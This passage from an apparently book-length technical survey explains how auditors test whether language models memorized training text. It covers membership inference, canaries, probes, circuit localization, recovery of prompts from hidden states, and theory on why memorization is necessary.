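Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to the ideal comparison. The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data for its model OLMo 2 1B and the order in which the model saw them. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training, replacing 0.135% of those tokens with new documents. To choose the new documents, they made 7,814 pairs of similar source, length and difficulty, then picked one document from each pair at random. The institute's original model, which had seen none of the paired documents, served as the comparison model.

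In each of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the model was exposed to one document once and the other was left out. Codelength fell by an average of 0.032 bits per token more for the inserted document than for its partner. The inserted document showed the larger reduction in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real. But it varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 0.045 bits per token, which makes individual documents hard to identify. Even with the exact twin as a reference, the AUC was 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test identified only 3.8% of members. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the flagged documents would therefore be non-members. Dividing each score by its estimated uncertainty raised the share of members identified to 8.8%.

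Outsiders don't have an exact twin of the model, but a reference trained with the same recipe and data in a different order did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.745. Using the published checkpoint from just before this stage as the reference gave 0.603. Without a reference, the loss test scored 0.519 and the best alternative scored 0.566. Part of the 0.68 in *OLMo-Detect* may therefore reflect differences in difficulty, which Shi and colleagues did not match.

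The test detects some types of text more easily than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type, it detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. For papers, the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures. The test detected 6% of papers after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The last three rates are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

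The experiment is also close to the direct test of training order described earlier. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 training steps had an initial effect about four times as large as those inserted near the end, because early steps changed the weights more. By the end of the stage, the early documents had lost at least 79% of their initial effect and the late ones about 18%, so the two groups ended up nearly equal. A different schedule for reducing the step size would change the balance between early and late documents.

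### Pooling many passages

Averaging over many passages may reveal a trace that is too weak to identify any one of them. Suppose that training on a document reduces the code length of its 100-token passages by an average of 3 bits relative to matched controls, and that chance differences between passages have a standard deviation of 10 bits. To keep false positives at 1%, the average reduction must exceed 2.33 times its standard deviation. For a single passage, that threshold is 23.3 bits, which only 2.1% of the passages the model trained on would reach.

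If the auditor averages over n independent passages, the standard deviation of the average falls to 10/√n bits. With 100 passages it is 1 bit, so the threshold is 2.33 bits. The expected reduction is still 3 bits, so the test detects the document 75% of the time.

Passages from one document aren't independent, however. They share an author, a subject and a vocabulary, and if the reference model happens to be worse at that subject, all of them will look memorized. When every pair of passages has a correlation of ρ, n passages are worth only

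n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 100 passages are worth about 17, and no number of passages is worth more than 20. The table shows the consequences.

| Passages | Members caught, independent | Members caught, correlation 0.05 | False positives if the auditor ignores the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 75% | 14% | 17% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 16% | 37% |

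The third column assumes that the auditor raises the threshold to keep false positives at 1%. An auditor who keeps the threshold fixed makes more false claims with each added passage, even as the result looks more convincing. Overlapping passages from a sliding window make this problem worse.

One remedy is to pool separate documents. Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, comparing the average score of 10 members with that of 10 non-members raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.949, and using 20 of each raised it to 0.990. With the exact twin as a reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting training at a 5% false-positive rate. Reaching the same detection rate took 14 pairs with the retrained reference and 87 with the published checkpoint.

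Pooling documents doesn't remove an error that affects them all in the same direction. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became easier to predict, because the model had trained on other papers. Their codelength fell by 0.061 bits per token, nearly twice the average effect of inserting a paper. Controls must therefore come from the same field as the papers being tested. Otherwise, a tester could wrongly conclude that the model had trained on papers it never saw, and a larger set would only make the false evidence look stronger. In the same experiment, a textbook threshold that should have flagged 1% of non-members flagged 48%.

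Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, deal with correlation inside a document by treating the whole document as the unit. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Split each document into chunks and compute several membership scores for each chunk. Combine them with weights learned from documents whose membership is already known.
2. Rank each chunk among chunks from known non-members to get a p-value.
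3. Combine the chunk p-values into one document score, the average of cot(πp).
4. Score a separate set of non-member documents in the same way, and rank the tested document among them, as in the conformal test.
5. For a collection, compare all its document scores with those of the non-members. To name individual documents, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their p-values.

The cotangent in step 3 gives great weight to very small p-values, which helps when a model has retained only a few passages. Suppose a document has eight chunks, seven with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.001. The cotangent is 0 for each of the seven and 318 for the other, so the document's average score is about 40. An ordinary average of the p-values would be 0.44, close to the 0.5 expected for a non-member. Step 4 keeps the false-positive rate correct even though the chunks are correlated, because the chunks of the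 control documents are correlated too.

| Texts tested | Training stage | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 0.755 | 15.6% |
| Synthetic articles | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 0.848 | 15.2% |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.970 | 53.5% |

On the scientific papers, averaging the chunk scores instead would have caught 7.4%. Collections were again much easier to test than single papers. When half the papers in a collection were members, the test detected a difference in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. But when Niu and colleagues limited the expected share of false claims to 10%, they could identify fewer than a tenth of the members.

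The guarantees hold only if the non-members are comparable to the tested documents. In the medical data, a control set with too many long answers pushed the share of false claims above 10% when members were scarce. The collection test also responds to any difference between the two groups, including differences in date or topic. Step 1 requires documents known to be in the training data, which someone outside the company may struggle to find.

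### Planting marked text before training

A rights holder who acts before training can create perfect controls. The rights holder generates many random strings by the same process, picks one at random to publish and keeps the rest secret. If a model later gives the published string a higher probability than the secret ones, the cause can't be difficulty, date or topic, because only publication sets it apart from them. Researchers call the published string a canary. Copyright traps apply the same idea to an author's or publisher's own works.

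The eight-digit identifiers that Tan and colleagues planted show how sensitive this test can be. After one appearance, the adapter stored 4.5 bits, which is far too few for extraction but makes the planted number about 23 times as probable as chance. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most one number in 23 can be that probable, so a comparison with many unused numbers would give a p-value of about 0.04 or less. After four appearances, the adapter stored 18.9 bits, and the planted number would almost certainly be more probable than all of 999 unused ones, giving a p-value of 0.001. One appearance in a large model's pretraining data would probably leave a weaker trace than one in an adapter's small training set. Repeating the planted text strengthens the trace, but developers often remove repeated text before training.

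Ordinary canaries work poorly with reinforcement learning, which left none of the planted identifiers in Tan and colleagues' adapter. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) plant a behavior instead. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and gives higher ratings to answers that include an odd pattern, such as a particular series of emojis. If the provider trains on those conversations together with the documents, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the pattern when a new document contains the marker.

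Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 small training runs for each of two datasets. Half the runs used the documents and half did not, and 1% of the training examples carried the canary. On one dataset the test caught 67% of the runs that had used the documents, at a false-positive rate of 10%, and on the other it caught 60%. With so few runs, the 67% figure could plausibly be from 33% to 77%. They set the threshold using 50 runs known not to have used the documents. An auditor testing a single commercial model has no such runs and would need another kind of control, such as secret markers that never appeared in any upload.

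### Contamination audits without token probabilities

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the questions were in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination, a model may score well by recalling the answers. Dataset inference suits benchmarks well because each benchmark is a collection. All the tests above that use token probabilities depend on the provider returning the model's true probabilities, and many commercial services return few or none.

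Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, describe a test that needs only the model's most probable next token. They request this token at chosen points in a document, first with the document alone and then with extracts from similar documents in the same dataset placed before it. The extracts tend to improve predictions on an unseen dataset because they show the model what this kind of text looks like. They more often worsen predictions on a memorized dataset by interfering with recall. Testing 16 tokens in each of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests.

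On 11 open models with known training data, this test separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.732 for a test based on word-for-word extraction. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, a weakness that also undermined the early membership tests. Lau and colleagues argue that a difference in date wouldn't explain why helpful context makes predictions worse. This is reasonable, but a comparison with unseen datasets of the same age would be stronger evidence.

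The method gave no clear result on any of the five commercial models tested. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models scored about the same on datasets they had probably seen as on new ones from 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. This doesn't show that the five models are free of contamination, so an auditor should record the result as inconclusive.

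## Finding what is held inside the model

The tests so far use a model's outputs and token probabilities. With open weights, the auditor can also switch off parts of the network to see which ones a recitation depends on, or read its activations to find information that never appears in the output. This introduces a new kind of error, because the auditor may find information that the model holds but doesn't use, and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

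### Switching off parts of the network

Localization means finding components (single weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers) whose removal stops the model from reproducing one passage but not others. Researchers estimate how much each component contributes to the passage, switch off the top-ranked ones, and measure the passage's codelength again. They also have to measure the codelengths of other passages, as these invented figures for 50-token suffixes show.

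| Passage | Bits before | Bits without set A | Bits without set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage under test | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Other memorized passages, on average | 10 | 12 | 55 |
| Unseen passages, on average | 150 | 151 | 158 |

Removing either set stops the recitation, but removing set B also stops the other recitations, so set B does something more general than hold this passage.

Nobody knows where ordinary training stores a passage, so it is hard to check whether a localization method is right. In 2024 Chang and colleagues tested methods on passages whose location they had chosen. They froze a model except for a small set of neurons, trained those on a new passage, and checked whether various methods could find those neurons. If the passage is in 100 of 10,000 neurons, selecting 100 at random would find one of them on average, so a method that selects 100 and finds 60 is clearly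 detecting something. The best methods came from pruning, a technique for shrinking networks by removing parts they don't need. But on passages from the original training data, even the good methods selected neurons that weren't specific to one passage.

A method can pass the planting test and still fail in practice. The experimenters confined the planted passage to a few neurons, while ordinary training can spread a passage over the whole network. Removing a component can also stop the model from reciting a passage held elsewhere, if the model needs that component to recognise the prompt.

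### A circuit for recitation

A more detailed approach is to look for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between components that accounts for a behaviour. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for circuits in GPT-Neo-125m, a small open model with about 32,500 connections. They tested the model on about 16 million Wikipedia passages and kept the 4,047 whose second 50 tokens it reproduced exactly.

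They then shortened each prompt until the model stopped reproducing the memorized text, and noted the token where it diverged. For a page about a Polish weightlifter called Marek, the original has a full stop after "weightlifter", but the model predicts "who" instead. This let them study both what makes the model produce the token that starts the recitation and what keeps it reciting after that token.

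Lasy and colleagues mainly used activation patching. In this method, software runs the model on two similar inputs, copies activations from one run into the other at chosen connections, and records how the output changes. To save time, they estimated most of these effects from gradients. They looked for the fewest connections that reproduced at least 85% of the full effect, and found 141 for starting a recitation and 14 for continuing one. Circuits of randomly chosen connections had almost no effect.

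Patching the 141 "starting" connections during a recitation cut the share of cases in which the model chose the memorized token from 97% to about 13%. The 14 "continuing" connections had only 41% of the full effect at the point where a recitation starts. Patching those 14 also reduced recitation of other kinds of text, from 77.6% to 10.2% on computer code and from 90.5% to 4.5% on general web pages. Restoring a recitation was much harder, and neither set of connections raised the share above 24% on web pages.

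Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger determines when recitation starts, while the stored text is spread more widely through the model. This would also explain why Stoehr and colleagues found in 2024 that memorized paragraphs in the same model were hard to corrupt, even by changing the 0.1% of weights that seemed most involved.

The idea is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. To study how recitation starts, the researchers copied activations from a similar sentence that the model had not memorized but that led it to predict the same next token. For a sentence about a South Korean fencer, they used one about a South Korean sprinter, which made the model predict a full stop. The patch may therefore have carried over a preference for a full stop rather than anything related to recall. Many of the 4,047 passages also seem to be formulaic biographies of athletes,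 and without matched controls it is unclear how many the model could have completed without memorizing them. Both circuits performed poorly when the researchers set activations to zero or to an average instead of copying them from the matched sentence, though such crude replacements can disrupt a network for unrelated reasons.

### Stored examples and shared features

Huang, Yang and Potts argued in 2024 that models may have no separate mechanism for reciting memorized text. They inserted chosen passages into the continued training of Pythia models, an open family with public training data. They concluded that the model rebuilds a memorized passage largely from the states it uses for language in general. Those states are spread across the network and encode high-level features of the text, and an ordinary language model would predict many of the recited tokens anyway. If they are right, it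 will be hard to remove a passage without damaging the rest of the model.

A 2023 experiment by Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic suggests how a network could hold both individual examples and general knowledge. They trained toy networks to compress long lists of numbers, mostly zeros, into two numbers and then rebuild the lists. Two numbers define a point on a plane, so the researchers could draw what each network had stored. With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction on the plane, and these directions were evenly spaced. With many examples, it gave directions to features instead, meaning individual positions in the list, which are useful for rebuilding any example. With an intermediate number, neither arrangement was clean, and errors on unseen lists peaked. This is another case of the double descent described earlier.

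In a real model, the two kinds of storage probably develop side by side. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed memorized passages through the training of Pythia models in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on memorized passages diverged from the loss on control passages within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages, nearly twice the share for the controls. Its score on a basic grammar test was only then levelling off, so much of the memorization happened while it was still learning grammar.

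Eichin and colleagues also worked out how training on one text changes the loss of another. To a close approximation, for a small step,

change in loss on x = −(sensitivity of x) × (size of the update) × cos(angle between them).

The sensitivity is the length of the gradient, which points in the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest. Here the update is the amount training subtracts from the weights, so a positive cosine means the step lowers the loss on x. When the researchers simulated training on a passage at saved points of the run, the average cosine with the passage's own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the data, about 0.25 for those that occurred up to five times, and 0.18 for controls.

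Updates from other texts tended to weaken the model's retention of the frequent passages but had little net effect on the rare ones. This may be why some passages need many repetitions while others are retained after a few. Each repetition of a frequent passage would restore what other updates keep overwriting. But each group had only 32 passages, and the simulated updates left out part of the real training procedure.

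The same team could stop recitation in the finished model by changing a small set of parameters, mostly in the lower layers. Huang and colleagues may therefore have been too pessimistic about isolating recitation, although a parameter that can stop a recitation does not necessarily store its wording. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) tests removing whole attention heads to stop recitation.

Before trying to find where a model stores a passage, an auditor should confirm that the model reproduces it verbatim on the auditor's own equipment. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorized by the same models. The likely cause was small numerical differences between computers, since only a few tokens per passage differed.

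### Reading activations with a probe

Localization starts from something the model recites. Researchers use probes to look for information the model may never output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text from the model's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a threshold.

Suppose a model reads "Snow fell on Tuesday" and answers the question "Did it rain or snow?" An auditor trains a probe on the activations just before the answer, using many such reports, and it predicts the day with 99% accuracy, so the activations contain the day. But if the auditor replaces the part of the activations that encodes "Tuesday" with the part that encodes "Friday", the model still answers "snow". The day is left over from reading the sentence, and the model isn't using it to answer this question. If the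 question is "Which day did it snow?" and the same replacement changes the answer to "Friday", the model is using the day.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on data in which a linguistic property did not help with the task, and probes still recovered the property reliably. Information can also be present before a model can express it. In Pythia 6.9B, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that a probe could tell early in training whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, before the model's predictions reflected this. The model's output layer was reading the activations along a different direction from the probe.

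A probe can also succeed by learning the answers itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this. If the real task is to label words as nouns or verbs, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. The activations can't contain these labels, so a probe can only get them right by learning which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang, who devised the check, call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. With invented numbers:

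| Probe | Accuracy on the real task | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| Linear | 94% | 60% | 34 points |

The larger probe is more accurate, but the linear one is better evidence about the model.

Audits need another control when the probe compares two sets of texts, such as members and non-members, because the probe could be detecting a difference in date or style. The same problem spoiled the early membership tests. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions in training data, therefore counts a probe's accuracy as evidence about training only if it exceeds the accuracy of both a probe with randomised labels and the best classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the sets.

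A probe's failure to detect a property is weak evidence that the property is absent. The probe may have been applied to the wrong layer, or the information may be in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have often taken low accuracy to mean that a property is absent.

To find out whether the model uses the information, the auditor has to intervene, as in the example with the days:

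1. Choose two inputs that differ in the property and are otherwise alike.
2. Record the activations from both runs.
3. Copy the part that encodes the property from one run into the other, and let the model finish.
4. Check whether the answer changes to match the new value.
5. Repeat with a random change of the same size, to see whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

If the answer changes in step 4 but not in step 5, the model was using the information. If it doesn't change at all, the result is less clear, because the model may have a second copy of the information at another position or layer.

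### When the model learned something

Probes can detect more than the content of a text. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's activations also show when it learned something, which is part of what we call the training circumstances. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias, so that the model could not draw on earlier training. They then divided the people into six groups and trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on one group after another.

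Afterwards they gave the model new questions about the aliases and averaged its activations for each group. Along one direction, the six averages lay in the order the model had been trained on the groups. A linear probe could tell whether a person came from the first or the last group with more than 90% accuracy, even for people not in the probe's training data. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80%. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart.

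The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. Accuracy fell to chance (50%) when they shuffled the labels, trained the model on all the groups mixed together from the start, or used a model without this training. When they matched the early and late groups on 13 statistics, including activation size and the model's confidence in its next token, accuracy stayed about the same at most token positions.

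The direction seems to reflect mainly how recently the model last trained on a group. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it again on one of the middle groups, that group moved to the "most recent" end. Training longer on a group also moved it that way, so an old text with many repetitions might look recent. Recency doesn't explain everything, however. After 30 more passes over all the groups mixed together, the model had seen them equally recently, but the probe could still tell the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy.

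The model kept a rough record of when it had learned about a person, but very little about when it had seen each text. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe could tell which stage a particular question came from only about 60% of the time, and even that weak signal disappeared after further mixed training.

After extra training on examples, the model could itself report the stage for about 80% of the people not in those examples. This shows that the model can access the information, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models use it in normal operation. Nobody has yet shown that the method can date documents from a model's main training run. The researchers think it might, because the direction they computed from the last two groups also put the earlier groups in the right order.

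### Where an answer came from

An auditor may also want to know the source of what a model says. The simplest question is whether an answer came from the context or from the weights, and the auditor can ask the model directly. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines how models answer this question. A model could reread the document, judge whether the answer agrees with what it already knows, or rely on a trace left in the key-value cache when it gave the original answer.

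To separate these possibilities, the researchers let a model answer a question about a document, changed selected entries in the cache, and then asked the model where its answer had come from. Changing the stored values for the question and answer tokens in a particular direction could change the source the model reported, and this worked across different facts. The same change also affected which source the model used to answer, even when this went against its instructions. This is good evidence for a trace in the cache, and stronger than a probe could have given, because the researchers altered the trace and saw the behaviour change. But the trace only distinguishes answers drawn from the document in the context from answers drawn from the weights, and doesn't identify a training text.

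Researchers mostly use outside tools to identify the training text behind an answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 fake encyclopedia articles, trained several models on them, and tested methods that rank the articles by how likely each is to be the source of a given answer. Adding evidence from the models' activations to an ordinary text search usually beat the best text search alone. A ranking always puts some document first, even when the true source is missing, so an auditor has to make sure the true source is among the candidates.

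### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) claims that a transformer loses no information from its context. The hidden state at a token is the vector the network computes for that position at a given layer. The paper reports that different prompts practically always produce different hidden states at the last token, a property called injectivity. If so, the prompt can in principle be worked out from that one vector.

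The argument concerns which weights would give two different prompts identical last states. The distance between the states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. With a single weight θ, for example, the difference might be θ² − 2θ, which is zero only at θ = 0 and θ = 2. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling either value.

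Nikolaou and colleagues show that for any two prompts, some weights give different states, so the distance between the states isn't zero for all weights. The number of possible prompts up to a given length is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once. They also prove that ordinary training steps can't move randomly chosen weights onto the thin set where two different prompts give the same state. Someone would have to build such an exception deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens exactly the same vector.

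To check this on real models, they ran 100,000 prompts through each of several models and compared all 5 billion pairs of last-token states. No two states were the same. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, well above the 0.000001 threshold for calling two states identical. They then took the 10 prompts with the closest states and appended each token in the vocabulary to each of them, one at a time. This gave about 343 billion pairs for Google's Gemma 3 1B, and again no two states were identical.

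Their recovery algorithm, SipIt, uses the fact that a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it:

1. Take the hidden state at the first position. Run the model on candidate tokens until one produces the same state. That is the first token.
2. Keep that token, and try candidates for the second position until the state there matches.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. SipIt also uses gradients to try likely tokens first. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Słowikowski and Majewski independently ran the published code on 100 ten-token prompts and also recovered every one (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026).

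Their own, slower method recovered up to 97.5% of prompts exactly, and most of its errors were in common words such as "the" rather than content words. Wrong tokens were detectable because the states computed from them no longer matched the real ones, so an auditor can check a recovered prompt without having the original. Anyone who has the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of a layer should treat those states as a copy of the user's text.

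### Finite precision and single states

The proof assumes that weights and activations are real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. For short prompts, this matters less than one might expect. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights to 4 bits. Von Strauss (2025, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*) rounded the activations instead, a more direct test, and found no collisions at 8 bits and a few at 4. For the hardest pairs of prompts, the separation also shrank as the context grew.

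For long contexts, simple counting sets a limit. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, it can hold at most

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits.

At 3 bits per token, the figure assumed earlier for an unmemorized novel, ordinary text exceeds the capacity of a single state after about 22,000 tokens. Beyond that length there are more plausible texts than possible states, so some texts must share a state. The model accepts contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. This limit on a single state does not apply to the whole key-value cache, which grows with the text.

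In practice, a single state yields far less than this limit. SipIt works because it uses the state at every position and has to find only one new token from each. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from the last state alone to future work, and attempts by others have had limited success. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained a small transformer to predict the next token, froze it, and then trained a second network to rebuild a 512-token input from the last state. The second network got 5.0% of the tokens right, hardly more than the 4.7% it got with an untrained transformer. It got 33.5% right with a transformer of the same design that Badger had trained to store its input. The vector could therefore hold much more of the text, but predicting the next token had not required the model to store it, as one would expect from Clark's 007 principle.

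*Rep2Text* (2025) did better with shorter texts and Llama 3.1 8B. It measured recovery partly by ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in individual words from 0 to 1. The score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token texts to 0.36 for 64-token ones, while the general topic survived much better. With this method, the subject of a text can be recovered from one state, but not all of its wording. A better method might recover more.

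These results don't contradict the proof, which shows only that the states differ, perhaps by very little. Similarly, two files practically never share a digital fingerprint, yet nobody can rebuild a file from its fingerprint. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing. This is probably true for short prompts, but it is little evidence that anyone, or the model itself, can read the information. A recorded state is still useful to an auditor who suspects a particular prompt, because the auditor can run the model on that prompt with the same software and settings and compare the resulting state with the recorded one.

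## Testing whether an incomplete record is enough for the model's behaviour

To find out whether a model needs the details it holds, an auditor removes some of them and checks which abilities survive. The procedure is much the same for the weights and for the context:

1. Choose tasks that plausibly need different amounts of detail, and score the intact model on each.
2. Remove part of the stored information by a fixed rule.
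3. As a control, remove the same amount at random from a fresh copy.
4. Score both copies on every task, and keep the scores separate.
5. Where possible, put the missing detail back in the prompt and see whether the ability returns.

Suppose an auditor does this to a model trained on news reports, with 200 questions per task (invented numbers).

| Task | Intact | Targeted removal | Random removal |
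|---|---|---|---|
| Recite a report | 90% | 6% | 8% |
| Give a date from memory | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Give a date, with the report in the prompt | 95% | 94% | 30% |

Recitation collapses in both copies, so that row alone shows very little. The other rows show that random removal broke the model, while targeted removal left it able to read. After targeted removal, the model retains enough to answer questions about a supplied report, but not enough to recall dates. The fall from 95% to 94% could easily be chance, because a score near 95% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

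### Rare cases that appear once

Clark's 007 principle suggests that a model could drop useless detail without performing worse, but a learner often can't identify useless details in advance.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, works this out for classification, in which a program learns to label examples, such as photographs of birds. The examples fall into many kinds (one species seen from one angle, say), and most kinds are rare. Suppose that 10,000 training photographs include 1,000 that are the only one of their kind. Of these 1,000 kinds, 500 each make up 1 in 10,000 of all photographs, and the other 500 each make up 1 in 10 million. If the labels can't be inferred from the rest of the data, memorizing the first 500 improves accuracy on new photographs by 500/10,000, or 5 percentage points. Memorizing the other 500 adds only 0.005 points. But the program has only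 one photograph of each kind and can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to memorize all 1,000 labels to gain the 5 points.

Feldman's general result is

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency of a kind and n is the number of training examples,

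τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

In the bird example, τ₁ is about 1/20,000, and 1,000/20,000 is again 5 percentage points. Feldman also calculates a more realistic case, with 50,000 kinds, 50,000 examples, and each kind's frequency inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above that of the best possible learner, which is about 15%.

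The argument assumes that the learner can't infer a rare label from the other examples, that many kinds of example have a frequency of around 1/n, and that memorizing one example helps with others of its kind. It also applies only to labels. In a language model, the closest equivalent of a label is perhaps a single fact, such as the birth date that follows a rarely mentioned name. The theorem gives no reason to keep the whole sentence containing it.

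Feldman cites some supporting evidence from differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model. In experiments by Papernot and colleagues, the method lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers. But it also adds noise to training, so reduced memorization may not explain the whole drop.

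### When a model has to store irrelevant detail

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which a learner must keep even the parts of an example that are irrelevant to the answer. In one task, each item belongs to a group and is a list of yes-or-no features. Suppose there are 100 groups and 1,000 features. Each group fixes 100 of the features, and coin tosses decide the other 900 separately for each item. The learner sees one item from each group and must then assign a new item to its group.

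The new item matches its own group's example on about 550 features and any other example on about 500. Choosing the closest example gives the right group about 74% of the time. Nine tenths of each stored example is noise, but a single example doesn't show which features are noise. A learner that saves space by keeping a random half of the features is right only about 40% of the time. If it could identify the fixed features, it could keep 17 of them per group, in less than 200 bits, and almost never be wrong.

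Brown and colleagues prove that for tasks like this, any learner with nearly the best possible accuracy must store an amount of information proportional to the size of the whole dataset, much of it irrelevant. They prove the same for a simplified version of next-token prediction, in which the learner sees the noisy beginning of a string and must later continue it from an unpredictable point, so it has to keep everything it saw, including the errors. They also trained small classifiers on the grouping task, and simple attacks recovered over 97% of the bits of the examples that were alone in their group.

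These proofs assume that the groups are independent and about as numerous as the training examples, so that many groups appear only once. With several examples per group, the learner can identify the fixed features and drop the rest. The independence assumption fits language poorly, because knowing one topic helps with the next. Brown and colleagues call it a significant simplification, but expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) likewise finds memorization necessary in settings with a single relevant example. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

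*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of rare things. If the theory carries over to language models, removing detail from the weights should damage recall of rare facts first and leave widely practised skills mostly intact.

### Deleting the directions that few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed detail from OLMo 2 7B and then scored it on many kinds of task. They chose what to remove by its curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. Near a minimum of the loss, a small change of size s in one direction raises it by about

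½ × curvature × s².

Earlier researchers had found high curvature around memorized examples, because a small change to the weights is enough to spoil exact recall. Merullo and colleagues point out that the sharp directions differ from text to text, so their curvature nearly vanishes when averaged over many texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the others averages 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 5 for every text averages 5. Directions with low average curvature therefore tend to be ones that few texts depend on.

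The edit works on one weight matrix W at a time:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. Record the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradients g that come back from its output.
2. Average the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ over all tokens. This gives two matrices, A and G.
3. Find the eigenvectors of A and G, which are the independent directions in which the activations and the gradients vary. The eigenvalues, μ for A and λ for G, measure how strongly they vary in each direction.
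4. Rewrite W as a sum of components, one for each pairing of a direction from G with a direction from A. The estimated curvature of a component is λ × μ.
5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total. Set the others to zero and convert the result back into ordinary weights.

For a matrix with λ values of 8 and 2 and μ values of 3 and 1, the four curvatures are 24, 8, 6 and 2, which add up to 40. The first alone makes up 60% of that total, so the edit deletes the other three components. Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to two of the weight matrices in the feed-forward part of layers 23, 24 and 25. They didn't need a list of memorized texts for the calculation, but they used one to choose which layers to edit.

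Before the edit, the model reproduced practically all of a set of memorized 48-token continuations from its training data, and afterwards it reproduced 3.4%. Ordinary text became somewhat harder to predict, with codelength rising from 4.25 to 4.51 bits per token. The edit's effect on the other abilities was between these extremes.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that survived |
|---|---|
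| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

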